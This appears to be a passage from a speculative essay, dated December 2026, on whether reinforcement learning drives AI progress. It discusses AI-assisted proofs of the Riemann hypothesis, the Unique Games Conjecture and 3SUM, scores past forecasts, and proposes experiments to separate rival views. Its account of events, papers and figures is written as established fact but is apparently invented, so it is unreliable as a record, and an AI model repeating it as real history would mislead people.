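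Other evidence suggests that AI is also improving quickly at less checkable work. The leading score on Epoch's tests rose from 65 percent in October to about 82 percent in November, although changes to the tasks or grading could account for some of the increase. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 can usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. It is less surprising that no model passes any task if the test drops those that AI has mastered. Professionals lost their lead in forecasting within about a year, but forecasts eventually receive an exact score, so Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably count forecasting as checkable work.

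The gap looks real, though the claim that it is growing seems unproven. The strongest evidence for Kapoor and colleagues may be the 17-point difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's work. The two models are nearly equal on benchmarks but evidently differ a great deal at a real job, so progress on checkable tests doesn't guarantee equal progress elsewhere.

### What reinforcement learning contributed

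All of these tests compare finished systems, so, like METR's trend, they can't isolate what RL contributed. The software around the model can also matter a lot. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers after the autumn 2025 contest and concluded that these design choices make a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model. Its *FutureEval* (2026) project also ranks models on a fixed prompt, which removes most of the software's effect but still doesn't separate RL from the rest of training.

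Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the labs may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, which may be improving as a by-product of general ability. If so, the rise from 0.14 to 1.12 could reflect transfer from checkable tasks. It could equally come from better pretraining or from undisclosed rewards for research work.

To separate transfer from the effect of undisclosed rewards, a lab would need to compare three copies of a model: one without RL, one with RL only on mathematics and code, and one also trained on rubrics. Graders would score legal memos and research plans from each copy without knowing which copy wrote them. The difference in scores between the first two copies would measure transfer from mathematics and code, and the difference between the last two would measure what the rubrics added. Comparing one model before and after all its RL would not separate these effects.

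## The mathematical results of 2026 measured against the criteria

Mathematics is the most favorable field for the forecast, because models start with plenty of pretraining and a program can check proofs exactly. If reinforcement learning couldn't produce a leap there, it would be hard to expect one elsewhere.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record was four in a year, so the recent annual rate is about 16 times as high.

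A fixed list has an advantage over the companies' own announcements because it includes the problems nobody solved. When OpenAI presented solutions to ten old problems in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many others it had tried. Many people have usually tried and failed to solve a famous problem, although how often papers mention a problem doesn't measure how hard it is.

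Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. The count therefore doesn't support the common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. That suspicion matters because a single counterexample can refute a conjecture, and a computer can look for one by trying huge numbers of candidates, which would depend more on computing power than on insight.

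### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The integral $\mathrm{li}(x)=\int_0^x dt/\ln t$ gives a good estimate of $\pi(x)$, the number of primes up to $x$. If the hypothesis is true, then for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate can be wrong by at most 1.1 million of them.

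The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a certain line. Between 1974 and 2020, mathematicians raised the share of zeros they could prove to be on the line from a third to about 41.6 percent. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised it to 67.2 percent. An employee had asked the model to attempt the hypothesis itself, but it failed.

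On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalization of it. He had worked with internal Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Reading the proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

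The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the theorem as already stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, and several checkers by different developers accepted every step.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement by Alpöge that gives some idea of who contributed what. The argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov found in the 1960s for a related problem about polynomials. To count the solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial in which each solution was a zero repeated many times. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, so there can't be many solutions. Checking that a zero is repeated requires differentiation, and nobody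 knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge writes that he was combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work to the corresponding situation for the primes. Claude then proposed replacing the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$, so a sum up to a trillion needs a million links. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish fellow mathematicians, and says there were tens of such moments.

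This sounds a lot like Move 37, though the account comes from someone who works for the company that built the model. Other experts can't yet say much about the ideas. After a very early look, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory to other fields. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one expert said that Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

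### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, along with several hundred other results. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns networks in which every point must get one of $k$ colours. Each link has a rule that, given the colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, you can find it easily by trying each colour for one point and letting the rules determine the rest.

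It is a different matter when a few rules have to be broken. The conjecture says that for any small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to tell networks where a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules can hold from networks where at most a share $\delta$ can. (NP-hard means that no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP, which hardly anyone believes.)

Many other results depend on this one. One concerns splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the maximum number of such links. The proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

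People seem to have contributed little to this proof beyond the earlier literature. OpenAI listed no human authors, and Torres cites a report by Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes that most of the October results came from a single prompt. But people were also getting closer to a proof by themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to release a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof.

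The best evidence of novelty comes from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), published the messages she sent him on the night of the release. She said that the proof contains a completely new construction, and that it felt like something written by a person on psychedelics, with much left unclear and a lot of name-dropping of earlier work. She had little to gain from praising it. But this was a first reading, and Aaronson added that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human.

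### 3SUM and shortest paths

The third case concerns two assumptions about how fast computers can solve everyday problems. In 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, and a straightforward method takes about $n^2$ steps. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, the task is to find the shortest route between every pair of $n$ places, which takes about $n^3$ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and they used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard as well.

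On October 5, a paper by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both. Their algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, the first saves about 1 percent of the work on a million numbers. Halving the work would require about $10^{376}$ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The result is therefore useless in practice, but it removes the basis for a good deal of theory.

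An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The published version combines the model's ideas with theirs, so the model's share of the novelty is harder to judge than in the Unique Games proof. But their work shows that people could learn from the model. They improved on its proof, whereas the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles learned to find more of its moves.

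### Level

The best models have passed the best humans at finding proofs, as measured by open problems. The Unique Games proof is clearer evidence of this than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a strong mathematician and a model found together. Such a team can beat every unaided mathematician even if the model alone can't. Quanta Magazine remarks that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

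Models are also fast at finding other people's mistakes. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, written without AI, of the same generalized hypothesis. One specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof that they had found with the help of AI models.

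The models are not superhuman at everything mathematicians do. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that OpenAI split 372 results over 719 files, failed to attribute ideas and left in errors serious enough for a retraction. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objects that nobody understands the proof or can answer for it. Both complaints are about explanation, which proof checkers don't reward. But the writing may be the easier part to fix. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, says his colleague Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

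### Novelty, and the dissent

In September 2026 Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than presented. Both are long-standing critics of the AI industry, and in 2021 they co-wrote the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots".

They have a point about the summer's results. Anthropic itself said that its work on the zeta function drew on extensive earlier research by mathematicians. In May, OpenAI's model had refuted the unit distance conjecture in geometry. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers observed in July that it had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", as Quanta Magazine reports. But Gowers also held that no human deserved credit for the solution itself. New proofs nearly always use old mathematics, so the question is whether they use it in a new way. Gasarch mocks the double standard by saying,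 ironically, that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well.

On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. This result was also disputed, but over where the proof had come from. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes the rumours among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

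Gebru and Bender wrote before the three cases above, which date from October and November, and before AI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. The conjecture's co-author describes that proof in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). Their argument may well have been fair to the evidence available in September, but Moshkovitz's verdict on the Unique Games proof is hard to reconcile with a general claim that the models only rearrange what is known. The complaint about presentation holds up better. Huiberts argues that authors should tell readers which steps are new and which are well known, and that where OpenAI left this out, specialists have to work it out themselves.

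If mathematicians eventually reduce the Riemann proof's 17 million lines to a known strategy carried out with superhuman patience, the level of the achievement would be unchanged, but it would be much less novel. Alpöge expects a massive simplification, and Aaronson thinks distilling the ideas will take years.

### Cause

The cause of these results is much harder to establish than their level. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed a fair amount about how they ran the models.

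| Result | Model | Known details of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Zeta function, August | Unreleased research version of Claude | One agent coordinated the work and launched others about 60 times; formalized in Lean |
| OpenAI's ten problems, August | Internal version of Astra | Tokens worth about $2,000; people wrote the papers with the model, which then formalized the arguments |
| OpenAI's October release, including Unique Games | OpenAI model | Mostly a single prompt for each result; Lean proofs for some |
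| 3SUM and shortest paths, October | Internal Anthropic model | Two specialists simplified and strengthened the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Internal Claude models | Months of work guided by an expert; the whole proof in Lean |

The details of the zeta work come from Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, a history Claude wrote from its own logs. OpenAI's description of its August results appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

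Neither company appears to have said how much RL these models received, what rewards it used, or whether it included Lean proofs. Their ability could come from RL, better pretraining, synthetic reasoning of the kind Millidge describes, or a design change such as the "recurrent depth" that Astra reportedly uses. Long thinking, many agents and a proof checker may each also have helped during the run.

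The cost figures narrow the possible explanations a little. Willison takes OpenAI's $2,000 to be the cost of each problem, although the wording could also mean all ten. Suppose that tokens cost $10 per million and that one attempt takes 100,000 of them. Then $2,000 pays for 2,000 attempts. A model that needed a series of five steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, would have had no realistic chance with that budget. A guess in Understanding AI puts the success rate in August at no more than 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures tried. If every failure also cost $2,000, each solution cost between $40,000 and $200,000 once failures are included, which still pays for only 200,000 attempts at the upper end. So some kind of training had made the right steps fairly likely, and the solutions didn't come from blind sampling on an astronomical scale. The cost figures don't show which kind of training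 it was.

According to a headline in Williams's newsletter, OpenAI spent millions on its Navier-Stokes solution, and heavy computation during the run may have mattered much more there than in the cheaper results.

On November 23, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and OpenAI released one later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the theorem concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from an $n$ by $n$ grid of numbers. According to the theorem, no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of $n$. Anthropic showed that the number must grow at least as fast as $e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for some constant $c$, and OpenAI showed the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since two companies proved the theorem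 with different bounds, the ability to prove it probably doesn't depend on one gifted mathematician or one company's secret. But the companies share most of their methods, including RL, so the coincidence doesn't show which method was responsible.

To find the cause, a lab would have to compare the model before and after RL on these problems, with the same agents, tokens and access to Lean. It could also run the finished model without Lean to measure what the checker added, and with one agent instead of many to measure what coordination added. These separate effects might not sum to the total improvement, because each ingredient may be of little use without the others, like search and trained networks in AlphaGo. No lab appears to have published such a comparison for any of these theorems.

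Without such comparisons, nobody can infer from the theorems alone that RL caused them, but it remains a plausible explanation. The improvement came where exact rewards are available, as the theory predicts, and experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues and by Bailey and colleagues show that small models can gain new abilities by practicing with such rewards. The use of Lean during a run is no more evidence against RL than AlphaZero's use of the rules of Go.

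### Independence, breadth and speed

Nobody has shown that the results meet the criterion of independence. The models learned from centuries of human mathematics, and no lab has reported freezing all human input to see whether progress continues. But the Riemann proof suggests how human input might become less important, because one company's model supplied a starting point for another's. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6, with a result that OpenAI's AI had produced on a determinant related to Stepanov's method, and ends on November 16 with the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

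The mathematical results are impressively broad, with problems from number theory, geometry, fluid dynamics and the theory of computation. The Astra version that solved the August problems was an early form of OpenAI's next general model rather than a specialized prover like AlphaProof. Willison also notes that Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography in July, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who concludes that the methods should generalize to anything one can definitely test. That would be the middle version of the forecast. It may be right, but most sciences test their ideas in laboratories, which usually takes longer than the minutes a proof checker needs.

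There is little doubt that progress was fast. A year after AlphaProof's silver-medal result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold, which put them level with the best school students in the world. As late as August 2026, according to Understanding AI, AI had solved only three of the 50 research problems in a collection kept by Epoch AI, all among the less interesting ones. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved 16 months after the gold medals.

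This progress differs in kind from AlphaZero's four hours of training. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster calling the Navier-Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and ask whether mathematics is now close to being solved, as many people think chess and Go are. A game has fixed rules and one objective, but mathematicians also choose which questions to work on. Proving these theorems doesn't show whether a model can choose questions well.

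### How the forecasts did

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did so to a lesser degree, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. They reached 94 percent by September.

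Forecasts about particular theorems did no better. Just before Alpöge's announcement, the Metaculus forecast for a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis was about 2035, and in July it had still been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters there don't keep their predictions up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still long after 2026. When asked about a 40-day window, Claude gave a probability of 0.05 percent. In January, Gasarch thought the Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years.

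These errors favour the people who forecast a leap, but only on how capable AI would become and how soon. The FrontierMath and Metaculus questions were about what AI would achieve and when, so someone who expected all of it to come from better pretraining would have scored just as well. The results count most against sceptics who thought language models could not get beyond the mathematics in their training text by any method, and much less against those who doubt that RL is the reason for the progress.

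Forecasters may now be overcorrecting. In the week after the Riemann proof, a prediction market's probability that someone would settle whether P = NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5 percent had been too low.

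## Which observations would favour each forecast

The theorems of 2026 show how well language models can do mathematics, but not why, and most people who disagree about reinforcement learning can fit them into what they already believed. To tell the forecasts apart, we need observations that one view makes likely and another makes unlikely. Four views cover most of the disagreement:

- *More RL*: a pretrained language model needs only more reinforcement learning, with better feedback, to pass the best people at most intellectual work. Douglas and Schulman are close to this view.
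- *No human data*: learning from experience is enough, but a system has to do without human data to get far beyond people. Silver has founded a company on this bet.
- *Checkable only*: RL produces a leap where something other than human judgement can score the result, and little elsewhere. In Patel's September debate, Millidge named this as the likeliest technical reason for his own forecast to fail.
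- *New mechanism*: language models lack something that more RL won't supply. Graepel thinks it is explicit search.

Two of these forecasts can be true at once. For instance, search might be what open-ended work needs, and then *checkable only* and *new mechanism* would both be right about today's models.

Supporters of *Checkable only* also need to specify in advance which tasks count as checkable, or they can reclassify every success as checkable. For example, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights in forecasting on prediction-market questions and news headlines, with the eventual outcomes as rewards. These rewards are late and very noisy, yet the model matched or beat the accuracy of much stronger models such as OpenAI's o1, and its stated probabilities became much more reliable. If a late, noisy outcome counts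 as a check, then so does a company's profit, and few tasks would remain uncheckable.

*New mechanism* is similarly ambiguous, because a model might need search only during training. In the game experiments by Molfetta and colleagues, a separate program does all the searching beforehand, and the language model answers without its help. If that method led to a leap, Graepel would be right about search but wrong that the finished system has to keep an explicit record of its reasoning.

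### The tests

Few people who hold these views have taken a position on every row of this table, so several entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Observation | More RL | No human data | Checkable only | New mechanism | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model solves tasks that its base model fails in any practical number of attempts | Common | Rare, because pretraining narrows what the model tries | Common where a checker exists | Rare | Seen in small models on invented tasks; nothing published for a leading model |
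| A system with no human data matches pretrained models at general reasoning | Unlikely | Yes | Unlikely | Only if it has the missing mechanism | No |
| A language model becomes superhuman at chess or Go by self-play, without an engine | Yes | Yes, but a system without pretraining should do better | Yes | No | No |
| RL on checkable tasks alone raises blind-judged quality elsewhere | A lot | A little | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | No published test with blind judges |
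| Gains continue over three more tenfold increases in RL compute | Yes | No | Yes, on checkable tasks | No | Unknown; the published curves disagree |
| The ability disappears when a lab trains the same model without RL | In most work | In part | In checkable work | Mostly not | No lab has published this comparison |
| Experts adopt a model's methods | In many fields | Rarely | In mathematics and programming | Rarely | Early signs in theoretical computer science |
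| Written reasoning alone leads a model to steps that its own first guess rated at 1 in 10,000 | Often | Sometimes | Often, on checkable problems | Hardly ever | No published measurement |

The last row comes from Graepel's point, as 机器之心 reports it, that AlphaGo chose move 37 against its own intuition. To look for the same thing in a language model, researchers could record how probable the decisive step of a solution was before the model did any reasoning, then count how often the model took that step after reasoning in words, without a search program or proof checker. If it often took steps that had been improbable, that would be strong evidence against Graepel's view that a chain of reasoning is only intuition extended over more tokens.

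Several of the other tests are easy to get wrong. If a base model fails a problem in all of $n$ attempts, researchers can be about 95 percent confident that its success rate is below $3/n$. After 1,024 failures, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 340, which is workable for a user who has a proof checker and is willing to sample many times. Wu and colleagues allowed 16,384 attempts, which lowers the limit to about 1 in 5,500 if all of them fail. Even that many attempts seem rather few to support a claim that RL added something new to a leading model.

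The comparison in the row on compute needs a long range because the rival curves look alike over a short one. Suppose that a model gets half of its test problems wrong. Under the law that Tan and colleagues fitted, with $k = 0.1$, three tenfold increases in compute would cut its error rate from 50 percent to 40, then 32, then 25. Under the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, a model that had already made 90 percent of its total gain would make nearly all of the rest in the first tenfold increase, and the next two would add no measurable gain. Two or three tenfold increases would therefore be enough to tell the curves apart. But where RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, three more would make the whole training run use about 500 times as much compute. It is more practical to start with a small run and work up. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, so three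 tenfold increases ending at that size would start from a run of 100 GPU-hours.

Training the same model without RL would be the most informative test in the table, but a lab could easily understate what RL contributed. If the lab dropped only the final training stage, the model would still train on any synthetic reasoning written by earlier RL-trained models, and the lab might conclude that RL hardly mattered.

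Adoption by experts is good evidence of novelty, as when Go professionals took up the programs' corner patterns, but it doesn't show what caused the novelty. Adoption also takes time. Alman and Vassilevska Williams have already improved on a model's proof, but the ideas in the Riemann proof may take years to appear in other people's papers.

### A worked update

The standard way to weigh such an observation is to multiply the odds between two views by the ratio of the probabilities they give it:

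$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

Suppose the *more RL* and *checkable only* forecasts start out equally likely. A lab trains a model with RL on mathematics and code alone, then has lawyers compare its legal memos with those of the same model before RL, without knowing which is which. Suppose the probability that the lawyers clearly prefer the memos written after RL is 0.8 if *more RL* is right and 0.2 if *checkable only* is right. These numbers are made up, but they seem reasonable for a test on which the two forecasts disagree. If the lawyers do clearly prefer those memos, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of *more RL*, so its probability rises from 50 to 80 percent.

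Now suppose there is a second explanation. RL may have taught the model to write longer and tidier answers, and lawyers may prefer these even when the legal advice is no better. Let $s$ be the probability that this alone would produce the preference, whichever view is right. If the two causes work independently, a view that gave the observation probability $p$ now gives it

$$1-(1-p)(1-s)$$

With $s = 0.5$, the two probabilities become 0.9 and 0.6. The odds are only 3 to 2, and the final probability of *more RL* is 60 percent instead of 80. The observation is now more likely under both views, so it is weaker evidence about which is right.

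The lab can recover most of the loss with a better experiment. If it holds both sets of memos to the same length and format and so reduces $s$ to 0.1, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.28, and *more RL* ends at about 75 percent. This is why the comparisons that labs haven't published matter so much. Even a far more impressive result than a few better memos will hardly change the odds if it has several other plausible explanations.

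### Headlines that barely move the odds

A proof of a famous theorem is only weak evidence for *more RL* over *checkable only*. Someone who believes in *more RL* might have given a 50 percent chance to a result like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and someone who believes in *checkable only* perhaps 45 percent, since mathematics is the most checkable subject. Both would probably have given much lower figures, but only the ratio matters. A reader who started with equal odds would now give *more RL* about 53 percent.

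Ten such theorems are closer to one observation than to ten, because they came from a few closely related models at two companies, and whatever explains one of them probably explains most of the others. Multiplying the ten results together as if they were independent would raise the probability of *more RL* to 74 percent, which would overstate the evidence.

The proofs are also weak evidence against the other two views. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that current methods can handle mathematics and Go because the model of the world is already given: the rules give the next position, and Lean gives the next state of a proof. He says a system that learns its own model and then plans with it is still missing. A supporter of *new mechanism* can add that a team of agents with a proof checker is already a kind of search.

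Benchmark records have the same weakness. On Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, traders could bet on *Will scaling transformers lead to a 60% score on ARC-AGI-2?*, which concerns a benchmark of visual puzzles. The rules allow several forms of RL, and also synthetic data from other models, so a "yes" wouldn't show which of them produced the score. The market's probability isn't very informative either, since a single bet of 110 units moved it from 48 to 81 percent.

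Markets on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are even less useful for choosing between the forecasts. Soon after Sutskever said that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, The Information reported that the two largest prediction markets gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of announcing AGI the following year. OpenAI would choose both the definition and the date of such an announcement. Manifold's traders thought AGI was about equally likely to arrive before or after 2036, and all four views are compatible with either outcome.

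### Predictions with dates

The registered question closest to a row of the table is *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess*, also on Manifold, which was created by the user MP and runs to the end of 2028. For it to resolve yes, a model must beat a player rated at least 2700 without using a database, running code or building a chess engine for itself. The price was 61 percent in October 2025, 48 percent in March 2026 and 42 percent in June 2026, by which time the question had attracted 2,172 traders.

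The traders had some reason for doubt. In the tests by Bhaskar and colleagues, the better of the two leading general models was 529 points below the median grandmaster on the Lichess scale, which gives it an expected score of about 4.5 percent per game against such a player. Super grandmasters are much stronger than the median. But each model played only 32 games, newer models have since come out, and a gap of that size can close quickly if a lab decides to work on chess.

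A "yes" would be less informative than it sounds, because the question doesn't specify how the model has to learn. A lab could train a model to imitate millions of moves rated by Stockfish, and the model could then win without any RL or self-play. According to a clarification, the aim is to test a general model with no chess-specific training. If traders enforced that, the question would test transfer, and a model that had learned chess through self-play, as AlphaZero did, wouldn't qualify. The clarification also mentions blindfold play, which would help the model. A stricter version of *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess*, which stood at 55 percent in October 2025, rules out even a calculator, but it also allows a blindfolded grandmaster and any method of training.

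A better question for this dispute would specify the method. It could ask whether, by the end of 2028, a developer will publish a general language model that trained by self-play, with no engine's moves or evaluations in its training data, and that beats Stockfish in a match without an external search program. No forecasting site appears to have such a question.

The closest thing to a dated test of *no human data* is Ineffable's first public result, for which FutureSearch's median forecast is February 2028. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, the hiring of Junhyuk Oh suggests that the company will use AI to automate some of its research on RL. The result would need careful interpretation if that AI were a language model, because human writing would then have shaped the system indirectly, even if the system was not trained on any human writing.

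Oak Lab co-founder Sutton hopes for "massively superior" continual learning within a couple of years. He and co-founder Javed also want a system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts in five to ten years. Sutton estimates that computers become about 100 times as efficient in a decade, so the plan requires such a system to run on 2,000 watts with today's hardware. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already do better than that, which they could demonstrate without waiting for new chips. But he also expects results on the new path to get worse before they get better, so weak results in 2027 would be little evidence either way. Since Javed has no objection to pretraining, even success for Oak Lab would favour continual learning, not the removal of human data.

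### What would change their minds

Douglas came closest to naming a result that would count against him when he set a mid-2026 deadline for agents that can use a computer reasonably reliably. He made an exception in case everyone had simply been working on software instead. That exception is honest, but it lets him explain away a failure.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, treats the labs' spending as evidence. Labs were paying a supply chain of companies to build environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He couldn't see why anyone who expected a human-like learner soon would also be optimistic about this approach, since such a learner would pick up these skills on the job. A useful measurement would be how many new environments a lab has to build for each additional kind of work. If the number falls towards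 zero, that favours *more RL* over *checkable only*. If it stays level, that favours *checkable only*, though less strongly than Patel implies, because a lab in a hurry might buy an Excel environment even if its model would have learned Excel without it a few months later.

A working example would seem to refute Sutton's statement that the field has no instance of learning a model and planning with it. DeepMind arguably produced one in 2020 with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches using dynamics it has learned. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent has discovered. Sutton probably meant this, but such a model is much harder to recognise, and it would help their critics if he and Javed described an experiment that would satisfy them. Silver doesn't appear to have said what result would persuade him to go back to human data.

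Graepel's three questions to a critic, about uncheckable work, new scientific theories and medical treatment, can serve as his conditions. He asked them by early October 2026, before the proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, but those proofs don't meet the second condition because neither is a scientific theory. If an ordinary language model with more RL met all three, it would be hard to argue that it lacked a necessary mechanism. We would learn less from a failure, because none of the questions is about search. A model could fail because its rewards were poor, as the critic believed, or because it couldn't learn from its own experience, as Sutton would expect. The medical question is also partly about trust, since many sensible patients would want a doctor to approve the treatment even if the model had the better record.
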